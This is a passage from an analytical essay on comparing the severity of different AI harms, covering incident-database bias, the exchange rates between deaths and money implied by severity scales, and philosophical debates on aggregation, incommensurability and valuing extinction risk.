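Even perfect ratings would describe only reported incidents. Members of the public and specialists submit the reports voluntarily, and MIT warns that this biases the sample. Suppose, for example, that AI causes 100 fatal accidents and 100,000 discriminatory decisions in a year, and people report half of the accidents but only one in 1,000 of the decisions. The database would then contain 50 accidents and 100 discriminatory decisions, so discrimination would appear twice as common as fatal accidents when it was actually 1,000 times as common.

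This bias would be hard to correct for case A, whose victims rarely know what to report. For case B, a bank's fraud records would be a better source than news reports. Neither source would help with cases C and D, because no AI incident has yet killed a million people, and past incidents therefore contain almost no evidence about how likely such an event is. The tracker can be used to test experts' views about common harms, but testing their estimates of catastrophe requires other evidence.

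### AI Harmonics and the order of severity

Vei and colleagues use only the order of the severity levels, not exact scores. They argue that exact scores for AI harms are often arbitrary or inconsistent, and that people can more easily say which of two harms is worse. Their data come from the AIAAIC Repository, an open collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, which human annotators have labelled by kind of harm.

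For each kind of harm, they calculate AIH, a measure of whether the harms are concentrated in a few neighbouring severity levels or spread evenly across the scale. AIH is a variant of the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of it.

Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and Vei and colleagues conclude that these need the most urgent attention. The ranking stayed stable when they changed the order of severities, added errors to the labels and varied the number of labels. This suggests that labelling mistakes have little effect on the ranking, but such tests can't correct for incidents that nobody reported.

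Concentration is less clearly the right basis for setting priorities. When severities are numbers, AIH behaves like the ordinary Gini coefficient. Suppose one kind of harm has ten incidents, all with a severity of 10, and another has nine incidents with a severity of 1 and one with a severity of 10. The first kind did more than five times as much total harm, but its Gini coefficient is 0, while the second's is about 0.43. A regulator who prioritized the most concentrated harm would therefore address the smaller one first.

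Vei and colleagues also compare AIH with the Criticality Index, an older cyber-risk measure that averages the ranks of incidents. They treat a strong correlation between the two as confirmation that AIH works. But they also say that, for purely ordinal data, each measure is a linear transformation of the other (multiply by one fixed number and add another). For such data, a strong correlation is guaranteed, so it confirms very little.

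Averaging ranks can also reintroduce the assumption of equal steps between levels, which an ordinal method is supposed to avoid. In the example from MIT FutureTech, the chance of harm at or above each of the five levels is 100%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 5%. These add up to 2.55, which is the mean level when the levels are numbered 1 to 5. An index that adds such cumulative shares with equal weights is therefore an average of level numbers, even if those numbers don't appear in its formula.

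An analyst who wants to use only the order of the levels can compare the cumulative shares at each level. One risk is clearly worse than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level and more likely to reach at least one. This method doesn't require assigning numbers to the levels, but it often can't rank two risks. Of the two invented answers with a mean of 3.49, X has an 80% chance of Substantial harm or worse and a 20% chance of catastrophe, while the chances for Y are 100% and zero. To rank them, the analyst has to decide how much worse a catastrophe is than Substantial harm.

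## Setting exchange rates between kinds of harm

An assessor who puts two harms on the same severity level treats them as about equally bad. If one harm is measured in deaths and the other in money, the level implies an exchange rate between them, even if its designers never chose one. Wisakanto and colleagues explicitly set a rate of $10 million per death. Saeri and colleagues did not set a rate, but their levels imply several.

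### The rates implied by the Delphi study

We can find an exchange rate by dividing the amount of money at one end of a level's range by the number of deaths at the same end, counting every casualty as a death.

| Point on the scale | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied value of one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of level 3, Substantial | 99 | $100 million | About $1 million |
| Top of level 4, Severe | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
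| Bottom of level 5, Catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The last two rows differ because of the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. In the draft that the six pilot experts saw, both rows would have given $10,000.

All three rates are far below the one that American officials use. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million per death in 2025 prices. That is 14 times the rate at the top of level 3 and 1,420 times the rate at the top of level 4. At the official rate, a loss of $100 billion is as bad as about 7,000 deaths, and a million deaths are as bad as a loss of $14.2 trillion.

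Two harms on the same level needn't be equal, because the levels are wide, but the order of the levels still implies conflicting exchange rates between deaths and money. An accident that kills 100 people is Severe and a loss of $99 million is only Substantial, so a death must be worse than losing $990,000. A loss of $100 billion is Catastrophic and 999,000 deaths are only Severe, so a death must be less bad than losing about $100,000. No fixed rate satisfies both conditions. The rate could fall as disasters grow, for example because very large financial losses cause hardship and deaths of their own. This defence is weaker because the top level begins at $100 billion, which is far too small a loss to wreck the world economy.

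Other columns imply rates too. A leak of identifiable data about 1.1 million people is Severe, while an accident that kills 99 people is Substantial, so the scale ranks the leak as worse. This implies that one death is less bad than exposing the data of about 11,000 people.

Saeri and colleagues recognize the problem. They ask how many deaths would equal "systematic voter suppression and undermining of democratic institutions" and give no number, but their scale puts it on the same level as 1 to 99 casualties. They also doubt that authoritarian lock-in, meaning authoritarian rule that nobody can end, belongs on the same level as 1 million deaths, and suggest that more than 100 million might be closer. They think fixing the anchors would take a separate Delphi study.

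The choice of exchange rate can change which invented case ranks first, because the fraud in case B costs $3 billion a year and the pandemic in case C causes 5,000 expected deaths a year.

| Value of one death | Pandemic's expected loss per year | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million | $71 billion | Pandemic |
| $1 million | $5 billion | Pandemic |
| $100,000 | $500 million | Fraud |
| $10,000 | $50 million | Fraud |

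The fraud and the pandemic are equal at $600,000 per death. At all four rates, extinction, with 800,000 expected deaths a year, exceeds the fraud, and the biased filter comes last. An assessor therefore needs a defensible rate to compare the fraud with the pandemic, but almost any rate will do for the other comparisons.

### Paying for small reductions in risk

The official American figure is based on what people give up for a little more safety. *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people consider the risk of injury and death when they choose jobs and buy products. Economists compare the money involved in such choices with the change in risk.

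Suppose 10,000 workers each accept $1,420 less in yearly pay for jobs in which the yearly chance of a fatal accident is lower by 1 in 10,000. Together they give up $14.2 million a year, and on average one fewer of them dies. Dividing one worker's lost pay by the reduction in risk ($1,420 ÷ 0.0001) gives the same figure. This figure is called the value of a statistical life because nobody knows in advance whose life the money will save, and it doesn't measure how much money anyone would accept to die.

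The value rises with prices and incomes. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, so it has grown by 56% in 13 years. Whether it should vary with age is a policy choice. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt Law School, who had told the commission that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach.

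The method depends on small risks, so it is less clear what it measures in a catastrophe. Multiplying $14.2 million by 8 billion people gives about $114,000 trillion for extinction, roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that, so it can't represent what people are willing to pay. The method works better if it starts from each person's own risk. In case D, everyone faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a year, which an average American would pay about $1,420 to remove. For 340 million Americans, that comes to more than $480 billion a year. This total leaves out what each person would pay to save everyone else, or to let future generations exist.

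To cover discrimination, economists would need to find people who pay for a lower chance of it. Suppose applicants would each pay $60 to have a fair program screen them, and that doing so lowers their chance of a biased rejection by one percentage point. Each biased rejection would then be valued at $6,000, three times the financial loss in case A, and the extra $4,000 would be an estimate of how much people mind the wrong itself. But an applicant without savings may be unable to spare $60, however much she minds. Others will refuse to pay because an employer already owes them fair treatment, so it would be a mistake to record their answer as zero.

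To apply the same calculation to democracy, researchers would ask voters what they would pay to make an authoritarian takeover less likely. If 100 million voters would each pay $50 to lower the chance by 1 in 1,000, the implied loss is $5 trillion, or about 350,000 deaths at the official rate. But people often give similar answers in such surveys even when the changes in risk are very different. If the same voters would also pay $50 to lower the chance by 1 in 100, the implied loss falls to $500 billion. Payments also depend on income, so this method gives rich citizens more influence than poor ones over the value placed on elections, although each has one vote.

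### Asking which of two people is healthier

The Global Burden of Disease studies compare the health lost to different diseases and injuries around the world without using money. They put illness and death on one scale by giving each condition a disability weight between 0 (no loss of health) and 1 (a loss equivalent to death). Earlier weights came from a panel of health professionals. For the 2010 study, *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) instead surveyed the public, with 13,902 people taking part in household surveys and 16,328 online.

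Respondents read short descriptions of two people with different conditions and said which person was healthier. The researchers treated stronger agreement as a sign of a larger difference in severity. If respondents split evenly, the two conditions are about equally bad, while a split of 95 to 5 means one is much worse. Probit regression, a statistical model, converts these percentages into positions on a severity scale for all 220 conditions at once.

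The positions show how far apart the conditions are, but not where death falls on the same scale. Respondents to the online survey therefore also compared health programmes. Suppose they think preventing 4,000 cases of a lasting illness does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths. The weight of the illness is then 1,000 ÷ 4,000, or 0.25, so four years of living with it count as one year of life lost.

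Salomon and colleagues found broad agreement across countries and cultures, and concluded that earlier worries about cultural differences may have been overstated. The weights depend more on wording. In the 2013 update, Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues found that details in the descriptions affected the weights, although whether a condition was temporary or chronic made little difference. One weight rose from 0.369 in the 2010 study to 0.589, but the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, so some of that 60% increase may be chance.

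Disability weights could cover some AI harms directly, such as depression in somebody who depends on a chatbot. They can't cover discrimination as they stand, because a rejected applicant may be healthy. Researchers would have to ask a broader question, such as whether someone refused a job for her ethnicity has suffered a greater harm than someone with a broken wrist. Respondents may have agreed about health partly because "healthier" is a fairly narrow idea. If they were asked about "greater harm", two people could answer differently because one was thinking of pain and the other of injustice. Agreement about health is therefore weak evidence that people would agree about discrimination.

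Loss of democratic control fits the method even less well, because it happens to a society. Respondents would have to compare two countries instead of two people, and then say how many deaths are as bad as ten years without free elections. The last step is the judgement that Saeri and colleagues found so difficult, and the paired comparisons do not make it easier.

### Rating crimes against a stolen bicycle

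A large survey in 1977 put discrimination, corruption and killing on the same scale. Interviewers told 60,000 American adults that stealing a parked bicycle had a seriousness of 10 and asked them to rate other crimes in proportion, so a crime twice as serious would get 20. This technique is called magnitude estimation. Each person rated 25 crimes from a list of 204. Marvin Wolfgang and colleagues combined the answers and rescaled them as ratios to the theft of one dollar, and the US Bureau of Justice Statistics published the results in 1985.

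| Crime | Score |
|---|---|
| A bomb in a public building kills 20 people | 72.1 |
| A bomb in a public building kills one person | 43.9 |
| Someone stabs a victim to death | 35.7 |
| A bomb in a public building explodes and injures nobody | 24.5 |
| A reckless driver kills someone | 19.5 |
| A legislator takes a $10,000 bribe from a company for a vote | 16.9 |
| Someone steals property worth $1,000 from outside a building | 6.9 |
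| An employer refuses to hire a qualified person because of race | 6.4 |
| An estate agent refuses to sell a house to someone because of race | 5.4 |

The survey shows that ordinary people can rate such different wrongs. Respondents rated racial discrimination in hiring almost as serious as stealing $1,000 (about $5,000 today). The $5,000 figure is well above the $2,000 financial loss in case A, though the two figures measure different things.

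The scores can't serve as an exchange rate, because they compare single events and lose their meaning when added up. Dividing one score by another would make fewer than six racist refusals to hire equal to one fatal stabbing, and the filter's 20,000 rejections equal to about 3,600 stabbings. Killing 20 people with one bomb scores only 1.6 times as high as killing one person, whereas the scores for 20 separate bombs that killed one person each would add up to 878. Stealing $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 from outside a building scored 1.7, 3.6, 6.9 and 10.9, so a thousandfold increase in the loss raised the score by a factor of only 6.4.

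Survey ratings of severity reflect blame as well as harm. Respondents rated a bombing that injured nobody as more severe than reckless driving that killed someone. Many AI harms are unintended. A hiring filter that copies past decisions may discriminate although nobody at the company wanted it to, and respondents might rate this as less severe than deliberate discrimination, even if the applicants lost just as much.

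Some of the results are inconsistent. A bomb that injured 20 people scored 30.5, while one that injured a single person scored 33.0. The Bureau of Justice Statistics suggests that this may be because nobody rated the whole list. Other results reflect the attitudes of the time. A man who fatally stabbed his wife scored 39.2, while a woman who fatally stabbed her husband scored 27.9. Two people who willingly engaged in a homosexual act, then a crime in some states, scored 1.3, more than someone drunk in public. White respondents generally gave higher scores than respondents of other races, and victims of crime gave higher scores than non-victims. A new survey could include AI harms, such as a government using software to remove opposition voters from the register. Its designers would still have to decide whether to give victims' ratings more weight.

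### Incommensurable and incomparable

The failures so far could all be faults of technique that a better survey might correct. Some philosophers think the harms themselves are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common unit. Even without a common unit, we can see that a pandemic that kills 5 million people is worse than one misleading message to one voter. Two harms are incomparable only if no comparison holds between them at all.

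In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good, which is close to what others call incomparable. He also thought that valuing something properly can include refusing to compare it with other things. For example, someone who would consider leaving a spouse for a month in return for money has misunderstood what marriage involves. A citizen might say the same about selling a vote, which would explain why some people reject survey questions that ask them to put a price on democracy.

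Raz and others support this view with the small-improvement argument. Take two AI harms. In the first, an ambulance dispatch program fails and 40 people die waiting. In the second, fabricated recordings swing a national election, and the party that should have lost governs for four years. Suppose an assessor knows all the consequences and, after careful thought, judges that neither harm is worse.

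The two harms are not equally bad. If they were, any reduction in the first would make it the lesser harm. But if 39 people died instead of 40, which is clearly better, the assessor still couldn't say that the dispatch failure is less bad than the stolen election. If neither harm is worse than the other, then none of the three usual relations (worse, less bad and equally bad) holds between them.

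An opponent can reply that the assessor just doesn't know how the two harms compare. Perhaps a stolen election is exactly as bad as 212 deaths and nobody has worked it out. In practice, ignorance is often the right explanation, because the effects of four years of the wrong government are hard to predict. The argument therefore has to assume that the assessor knows the effects and still can't rank the two harms, although no real assessor is ever in that position.

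### Parity or vagueness

Ruth Chang accepts that all three relations can fail to hold, but denies that this makes the harms incomparable. *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par", which holds when two things are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Two harms can remain on a par after a small change to one of them, though a large change can make one worse than the other. For example, if the dispatch failure killed nobody and delayed one ambulance by a minute, the stolen election would plainly be worse.

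Chang argues for comparability in small steps. The one-minute delay is comparable with the stolen election because it is clearly less bad. The failure then gets slightly worse, again and again, until 40 people have died. Chang thinks that a small change of one kind can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, the harms are still comparable at 40 deaths, and since none of the three usual relations holds there, a fourth must.

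This resembles an old puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. The puzzle arises because "heap" is vague, and John Broome argued in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) that "better than" is vague in a similar way. The election is worse than a dispatch failure that kills one person, but less bad than one that kills a million. For some range of deaths in between, it is neither true nor false that one harm is worse, because the meaning of "worse" is not precise enough to settle it.

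Broome uses a principle about asymmetry to argue that the whole range is vague, rather than vague only at its edges, with parity in the middle. Suppose that at 12 deaths it is false that the dispatch failure is worse, but not false that the election is worse. Then the case for calling the election worse is stronger, and Broome thinks this is enough to make it worse. The principle rules out a vague edge next to a middle where neither harm is worse. Since the edges seem vague, he concludes that the middle is vague too. Erik Carlson and other philosophers reject the principle, so the dispute remains open.

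Broome and Chang would explain the same rating differently. On Broome's view, a team can make "worse" more precise by choosing a rate, such as 100 deaths for a stolen election, and several rates would be equally faithful to what people mean. This fits the small-improvement argument, because 39 deaths are less bad than the election at some of those rates and worse at others. On Chang's view, choosing one rate would misdescribe the harms, because at any precise rate two harms that are on a par would count as equal, or one would count as worse. Both views allow a team to report a range of rates instead of a single number. For example, a team could report the doubt that Saeri and colleagues express about authoritarian lock-in as a range from 1 million to 100 million deaths.

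### When a budget forces the choice

One argument that officials should state their exchange rates openly is that they have to spend their money on something, and every budget implies such rates. Suppose a regulator has $10 million. It can audit dispatch programs and prevent ten expected deaths, or monitor an election and lower the chance that someone steals it by one percentage point. Choosing the monitoring treats a stolen election as at least as bad as 1,000 deaths (10 ÷ 0.01), and choosing the audits treats it as no worse than that.

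The choice shows where the money went, but it does not prove that the regulator compared the harms in a common unit. The regulator may have repeated last year's budget or chosen at random. Next month, it may reject a project when doing so, given the project's costs, implies that a stolen election is no worse than 50 deaths. No fixed rate would explain both decisions. Even a careful choice between two harms on a par would imply a rate that nobody believed in.

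The officials have a stronger argument when they object to inconsistency. If one office refuses to spend $200,000 to save a life while another spends $10 million per life saved, moving $10 million from the second office to the first would save 50 people instead of one. This argument doesn't require putting a dollar value on a life, because it compares lives with lives. A similar argument applies to two programmes that both protect elections.

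Inconsistency can also do damage when harms are on a par. Suppose a regulator has a plan that would prevent 40 deaths. It switches to one that would protect an election, which seems no worse, and then to one that would prevent 39 deaths, which seems no worse than protecting the election. One more person dies than under the first plan. A fixed exchange rate would prevent this, as would a rule against adopting a plan worse than one already rejected. The regulator can adopt such a rate as a rule of procedure without claiming to know how bad a stolen election really is.

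The regulator may not need a single rate either. The monitoring is the better choice only above 1,000 deaths per stolen election, so if every rate the regulator finds defensible lies between 10 and 500, the audits come first. If the monitoring cost a tenth as much, that threshold would fall to 100, inside the range, and the regulator would have to decide on other grounds and state them.

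## Many small harms against one enormous harm

At the official American rate of $14.2 million per death, the $3 billion lost to fraud in case B is as bad as about 211 deaths. Suppose a regulator can either stop the fraud for a year or repair the faulty dispatch program, which will otherwise kill 40 people. At that rate, the regulator should stop the fraud, even though no victim loses anything close to a life. The fraud ranks as worse only because the regulator adds up losses of $10,000 across 300,000 victims.

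This assumes that smaller harms to many people add up to something worse than a grave harm to a few. Changing the exchange rate doesn't avoid the assumption, because at any fixed rate some number of losses outweighs a death. If the fraud instead cost 300 million people $10 each, the total would still be $3 billion and still equal 211 deaths, but hardly anyone would notice the loss.

### Comparing people one at a time

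In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), Taurek denied that such losses add up. He imagined having a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

If someone tells a person that five other people's deaths would be worse than his own, Taurek thinks that person can fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose only one life. In the same way, many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine. Taurek would rescue five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, but he thinks a person's loss matters because of what it means to that person.

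Taurek also argued from what people may do for themselves. Suppose a man could save either his own arm or a stranger's life. Taurek thought it permissible for the man to save his arm, and therefore for an outsider to save it for him. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, asked whether some difference between the man and the outsider could mean that only the outsider ought to save the life. One obvious difference is that the arm belongs to the man. Most people think we may protect ourselves even when an impartial outsider should protect others instead.

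Taurek set aside cases where the rescuer has a special obligation, such as an army doctor's duty to the soldiers in his care. Regulators arguably have a similar duty to the whole public, so an official might have to consider how many people would be harmed even if a private rescuer doesn't have to.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a more vivid example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is pinned by the arm under heavy equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving extremely painful shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match will last another hour, and his injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as his. In a short blog post, *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram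 (2006) doubted that most people share this conviction. He didn't test this, but philosophers' intuitions may not match the public's.

### From one death to enough headaches

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defended adding up even when it means that enough mild headaches are worse than a death. He began with harms that are close in gravity. One sprained ankle is worse than one mild headache, but surely not worse than billions of them. One broken ankle is likewise less bad than a large number of sprains. Norcross extended these comparisons into a chain, in which each step replaces a harm with a larger number of slightly milder ones:

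one death → many mutilations → … → more broken ankles → still more sprains → a vast number of headaches

If each item is less bad than the next, and "less bad than" is transitive, one death is less bad than the headaches at the end. (A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C.)

Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to reject a step or give up transitivity. Rejecting the first step means accepting that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Giving up transitivity can leave no acceptable choice. Norcross imagined a trolley driver who has to cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the death is less bad than the broken legs, the broken legs are less bad than the headaches, and the headaches are less bad than the death, then whatever the driver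 chooses, another option would have been better.

Norcross also argued that most people already accept trades of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, and its main drawback would be inconvenience, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Norcross thought it made no moral difference that nobody can identify in advance who will die because of faster traffic. He also rejected the reply that the victims voted for the system or benefit from it, because the victims include children and people killed by exhaust fumes who may never go near a car.

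Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reached a similar conclusion by considering risks of death. He argued that it is better for one person to die than for 5 million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five on average. But it is also better for those 5 million to run the risk than for each to have a headache for a day. By transitivity, one death is better than 5 million headaches. Someone who compares people one at a time can reject the first claim, because each of the 5 million runs only a tiny risk, but they would then have to accept about five deaths to prevent one.

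The official value of a death is based on similar trades. At $14.2 million per death, losing $10 is as bad as a risk of death of about 0.7 in a million, and 300 million such risks add up to about 211 expected deaths.

### Adding up only the harms that are grave enough

Many people think harms to different people can be added together in some cases but not in others. They think we should save a large number of people from being bedridden for life rather than save one person from death, but should save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, tried to explain both judgements. Under his principle, "Aggregate Relevant Claims", which is a form of limited aggregation, milder harms count against a graver one only if they are close enough to it in gravity.

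Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* describes several ways to decide when a milder harm is close enough in severity to count against a graver one. Under Voorhoeve's test, a harm counts against a death only if the person facing it could permissibly prefer avoiding it to saving someone else's life. Nobody may let a stranger die to save their own finger, so lost fingers don't count against a death.

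A loss of $10 clearly fails this test, but a loss of $10,000 may pass or fail depending on the victim. Suppose 15,000 of the 300,000 fraud victims lose all the money they had and, as a result, their homes. Their losses may count against the deaths, but those of the other 285,000 victims do not. The regulator then has to weigh 40 deaths against 15,000 ruined households, or 375 households per death, and could reasonably choose to prevent either.

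| View | 40 deaths or 300,000 losses of $10,000 | 40 deaths or 300 million losses of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up at $14.2 million per death | Stop the fraud | Stop the fraud |
| Taurek | Probably prevent the deaths; the number of fraud victims is irrelevant | The same |
| Scanlon's comparison of individuals | Prevent the deaths | Prevent the deaths |
| Voorhoeve | Depends on how many victims suffer grave harm | Prevent the deaths |

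The main objection to limited aggregation is that combining two choices can reverse both verdicts. Suppose paralysis is serious enough to be weighed against death, and a broken arm is serious enough to be weighed against paralysis but not against death.

| Choice | Group 1 | Group 2 | Whom to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 people face paralysis | 10,000 people face a broken arm | Group 2 |
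| Tuesday | 1 person faces death | 1 person faces death and 1 faces paralysis | Group 2 |
| Both at once | 1 death, 2 paralyses | 1 death, 1 paralysis, 10,000 broken arms | Group 1 |

In the combined choice, the broken arms no longer count because Group 1 now includes someone who will die. Each group has one death, so the two paralyses in Group 1 outweigh the one in Group 2. An agency that makes one decision on Monday and the other on Tuesday therefore helps the people it should turn away when it makes both decisions together.

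Joe Horton presented this as one half of a "fatal dilemma". The other half, Hart explains, is that if a limited aggregationist avoids the reversal, a losing group can become the winner even though the other group has gained more and stronger claims. Hart argues that the dilemma isn't fatal. One possible reply is that we should expect the reversal if a person's claim depends on what others stand to lose. Someone with a broken arm can reasonably ask for help ahead of a person facing paralysis, but not ahead of a dying one. This makes the verdict less arbitrary, but it doesn't settle whether the agency should treat its decisions separately or together.

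Limited aggregation is also hard to apply to risks. In case C, each person alive has about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of dying in the pandemic in a given year. At the official rate, avoiding that risk is worth about $9 to each person, so it may seem too slight to count against the loss of somebody's savings. But if the pandemic happens, 5 million people die, and each death is far worse than any fraud victim's loss. A limited aggregationist has to decide whether to compare the risks people face beforehand or the harms they eventually suffer, whereas someone who adds everything up gets the same expected loss either way.

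### What extinction costs if future people count

Adding up harms makes the largest difference at the top of the severity scale. Parfit compares a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 100 million births a year, the second war also prevents 100 trillion future lives. Counted in lives, the difference between the two wars is then about 12,600 times the difference between peace and the first war.

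The same assumption makes extinction even worse relative to the pandemic, because the pandemic would probably leave humanity's future about as long as before. The table shows how much worse extinction is under four ways of counting, before accounting for its lower probability.

| How future people count | Loss from extinction, in lives | Compared with the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 billion | 1,600 times |
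| At a discount of 1% a year | 18 billion | 3,600 times |
| In full, with a constant extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year | About 1 trillion | About 200,000 times |
| In full, for a million years | About 100 trillion | About 20 million times |

The first row fits the view that nobody is harmed by never being born. That view also changes where extinction belongs on Bostrom's grid. An opponent can object that if possible people don't count, nothing seems wrong with creating someone whose life will be pure misery. A defender can reply that the miserable person will exist and suffer, whereas not creating a happy person leaves nobody with a complaint. The first row also leaves out unfinished projects and the end of human culture, which people alive now may care about deeply.

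The discount in the second row gives harms less weight the later they happen. Economists have good reasons to discount money, which can earn interest, but these don't obviously apply to lives. At 1% a year, one death today would count as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. The figures in the last two rows depend on the assumption that future lives will be worth living, and if most would be miserable, their absence would not be a loss.

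The third row reflects a criticism by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that calculations of the value of preventing extinction often leave out the risks that remain afterwards. If the chance of extinction stays at 1 in 10,000 every year, humanity can expect to last about 10,000 more years. Removing the risk for a single year then adds, on average, 1/10,000 of those 10,000 years, or one year and 100 million births. If the risk were 1 in 1,000 every year, the gain would still be about one year, because humanity's expected future would be ten times shorter. A higher estimate of the risk therefore doesn't automatically make removing one year of it more valuable.

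Even this smaller gain is 125 times the 800,000 expected deaths a year among people now alive. The gain would be far larger if the danger were temporary. For example, if humanity survives a dangerous century and the yearly risk then falls to 1 in a million, preventing extinction now could again protect a future of about a million years. So the dispute depends partly on whether people will lower the risk and keep it low, which nobody can verify in advance.

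### How small a chance can outweigh a certain harm

If future people count, even a very unlikely extinction can outrank the fraud. If extinction kills only the 8 billion people now alive, its expected loss exceeds the fraud's equivalent of 211 deaths whenever its yearly probability is above about 1 in 38 million. If the loss is 100 trillion lives, the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 470 billion. An assessor who sets no limit on the number of future people can make the break-even probability as small as they like, so a large enough loss with almost no chance of happening can outrank any certain harm, however large.

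*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the problem with a dying woman who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her ten years instead, with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he then offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and she dies that night.

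Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for valuing uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features.

- **Recklessness:** for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, however tiny, that probability of some larger benefit is better.
- **Timidity:** in some cases, no increase in the benefit can make up for even a tiny fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** one prospect can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

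The trades resemble Norcross's chain, except that the devil exchanges probability for size instead of severity for the number of people harmed. The trilemma also applies to harms. A person who is reckless about harm would accept certain suffering for many years to avoid a minuscule chance of vastly more. A timid person would sometimes prefer an enormously worse harm that was very slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is especially hard to accept for harms.

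### Accepting the long shot

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, essentially accepts the reckless option. His main example is a choice between two uses of $2,000. One would certainly save somebody from dying of malaria. The other would pay for research into an exotic form of matter, with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Wilkinson considers the research the better choice even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. He thinks the same conclusion holds for a finite number of lives, if the number is large enough.

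Wilkinson argues that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings cast doubt on our reactions to tiny chances, though they don't show that ignoring a chance of 1 in 10^100 is a mistake.

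The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that we live only once and make too few decisions to expect extreme long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so their rare successes and many failures can average out. This reply is weaker for extinction, because everyone's efforts concern the same future, and once that future is lost, no other attempt can recover it.

Recklessness also leads to strange results. A ticket for the St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Any prize is finite, so the player should always want to exchange hers for another ticket, even though the new ticket is no better than the one she just used. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar problem affects every reckless theory,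 given some plausible assumptions. They also argue that a reckless person would prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit. She would neglect even the risk of extinction if doing so slightly raised the chance of infinitely many happy lives.

### Limiting value or ignoring small chances

One way to avoid recklessness is to put an upper limit on how bad a loss can be. An assessor might use this formula, in which *n* is the number of lives lost:

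badness = *M* × (1 − *e*^(−*n*/*M*))

If *M* is 10 billion, small disasters count almost in full, but no disaster can be worse than 10 billion separate deaths. An extinction risk with a probability below about 1 in 47 million could then never outrank the fraud, no matter how many future people extinction would prevent from existing.

The drawback is that each further death matters less as the total grows. If the total includes 50 billion deaths from past plagues and famines, another death today counts for less than 1% of its usual weight. Beckstead and Thomas object that the value of helping people now should not depend so heavily on distant events that nobody can influence. Wilkinson makes a similar objection using events in ancient Egypt. An assessor could count only deaths from now on, but distant deaths that nobody can prevent would still change how much preventable deaths matter.

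Another proposal is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas trace the idea to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The simple form of this rule gives different results depending on how finely the assessor divides the possibilities. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100,000 and the extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 comes from 20 equally likely causes. The total is above the threshold, but each cause has a probability of 1 in 200,000, so an assessor who examines them separately would ignore the entire risk.

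Beckstead and Thomas therefore describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. An assessor asks how likely an outcome *at least as bad* as the one in question is. If that probability is below a threshold, the outcome is used only to break ties. Dividing extinction into 20 causes then makes no difference. But the threshold still produces odd rankings. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, extinction with a probability of 0.99 in 100,000 would rank below a single death with a probability of 1.01 in 100,000. A chance just above the threshold could also still outweigh any certain benefit if the possible gain were large enough.

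### Whether case D depends on a tiny probability

At 1 in 10,000 a year, extinction has about a 1% chance of happening over a century. Engineers routinely plan for much smaller risks, and the lowest boundary in the military matrix is 1 in a million. The final ticket in the devil's series has a chance of success roughly 10^17 times smaller than the yearly chance in case D. Someone can therefore refuse the devil's last offer, or the research in Wilkinson's example, and still take case D seriously. Extinction also has the most expected deaths of the four cases, even if future people are given no weight.

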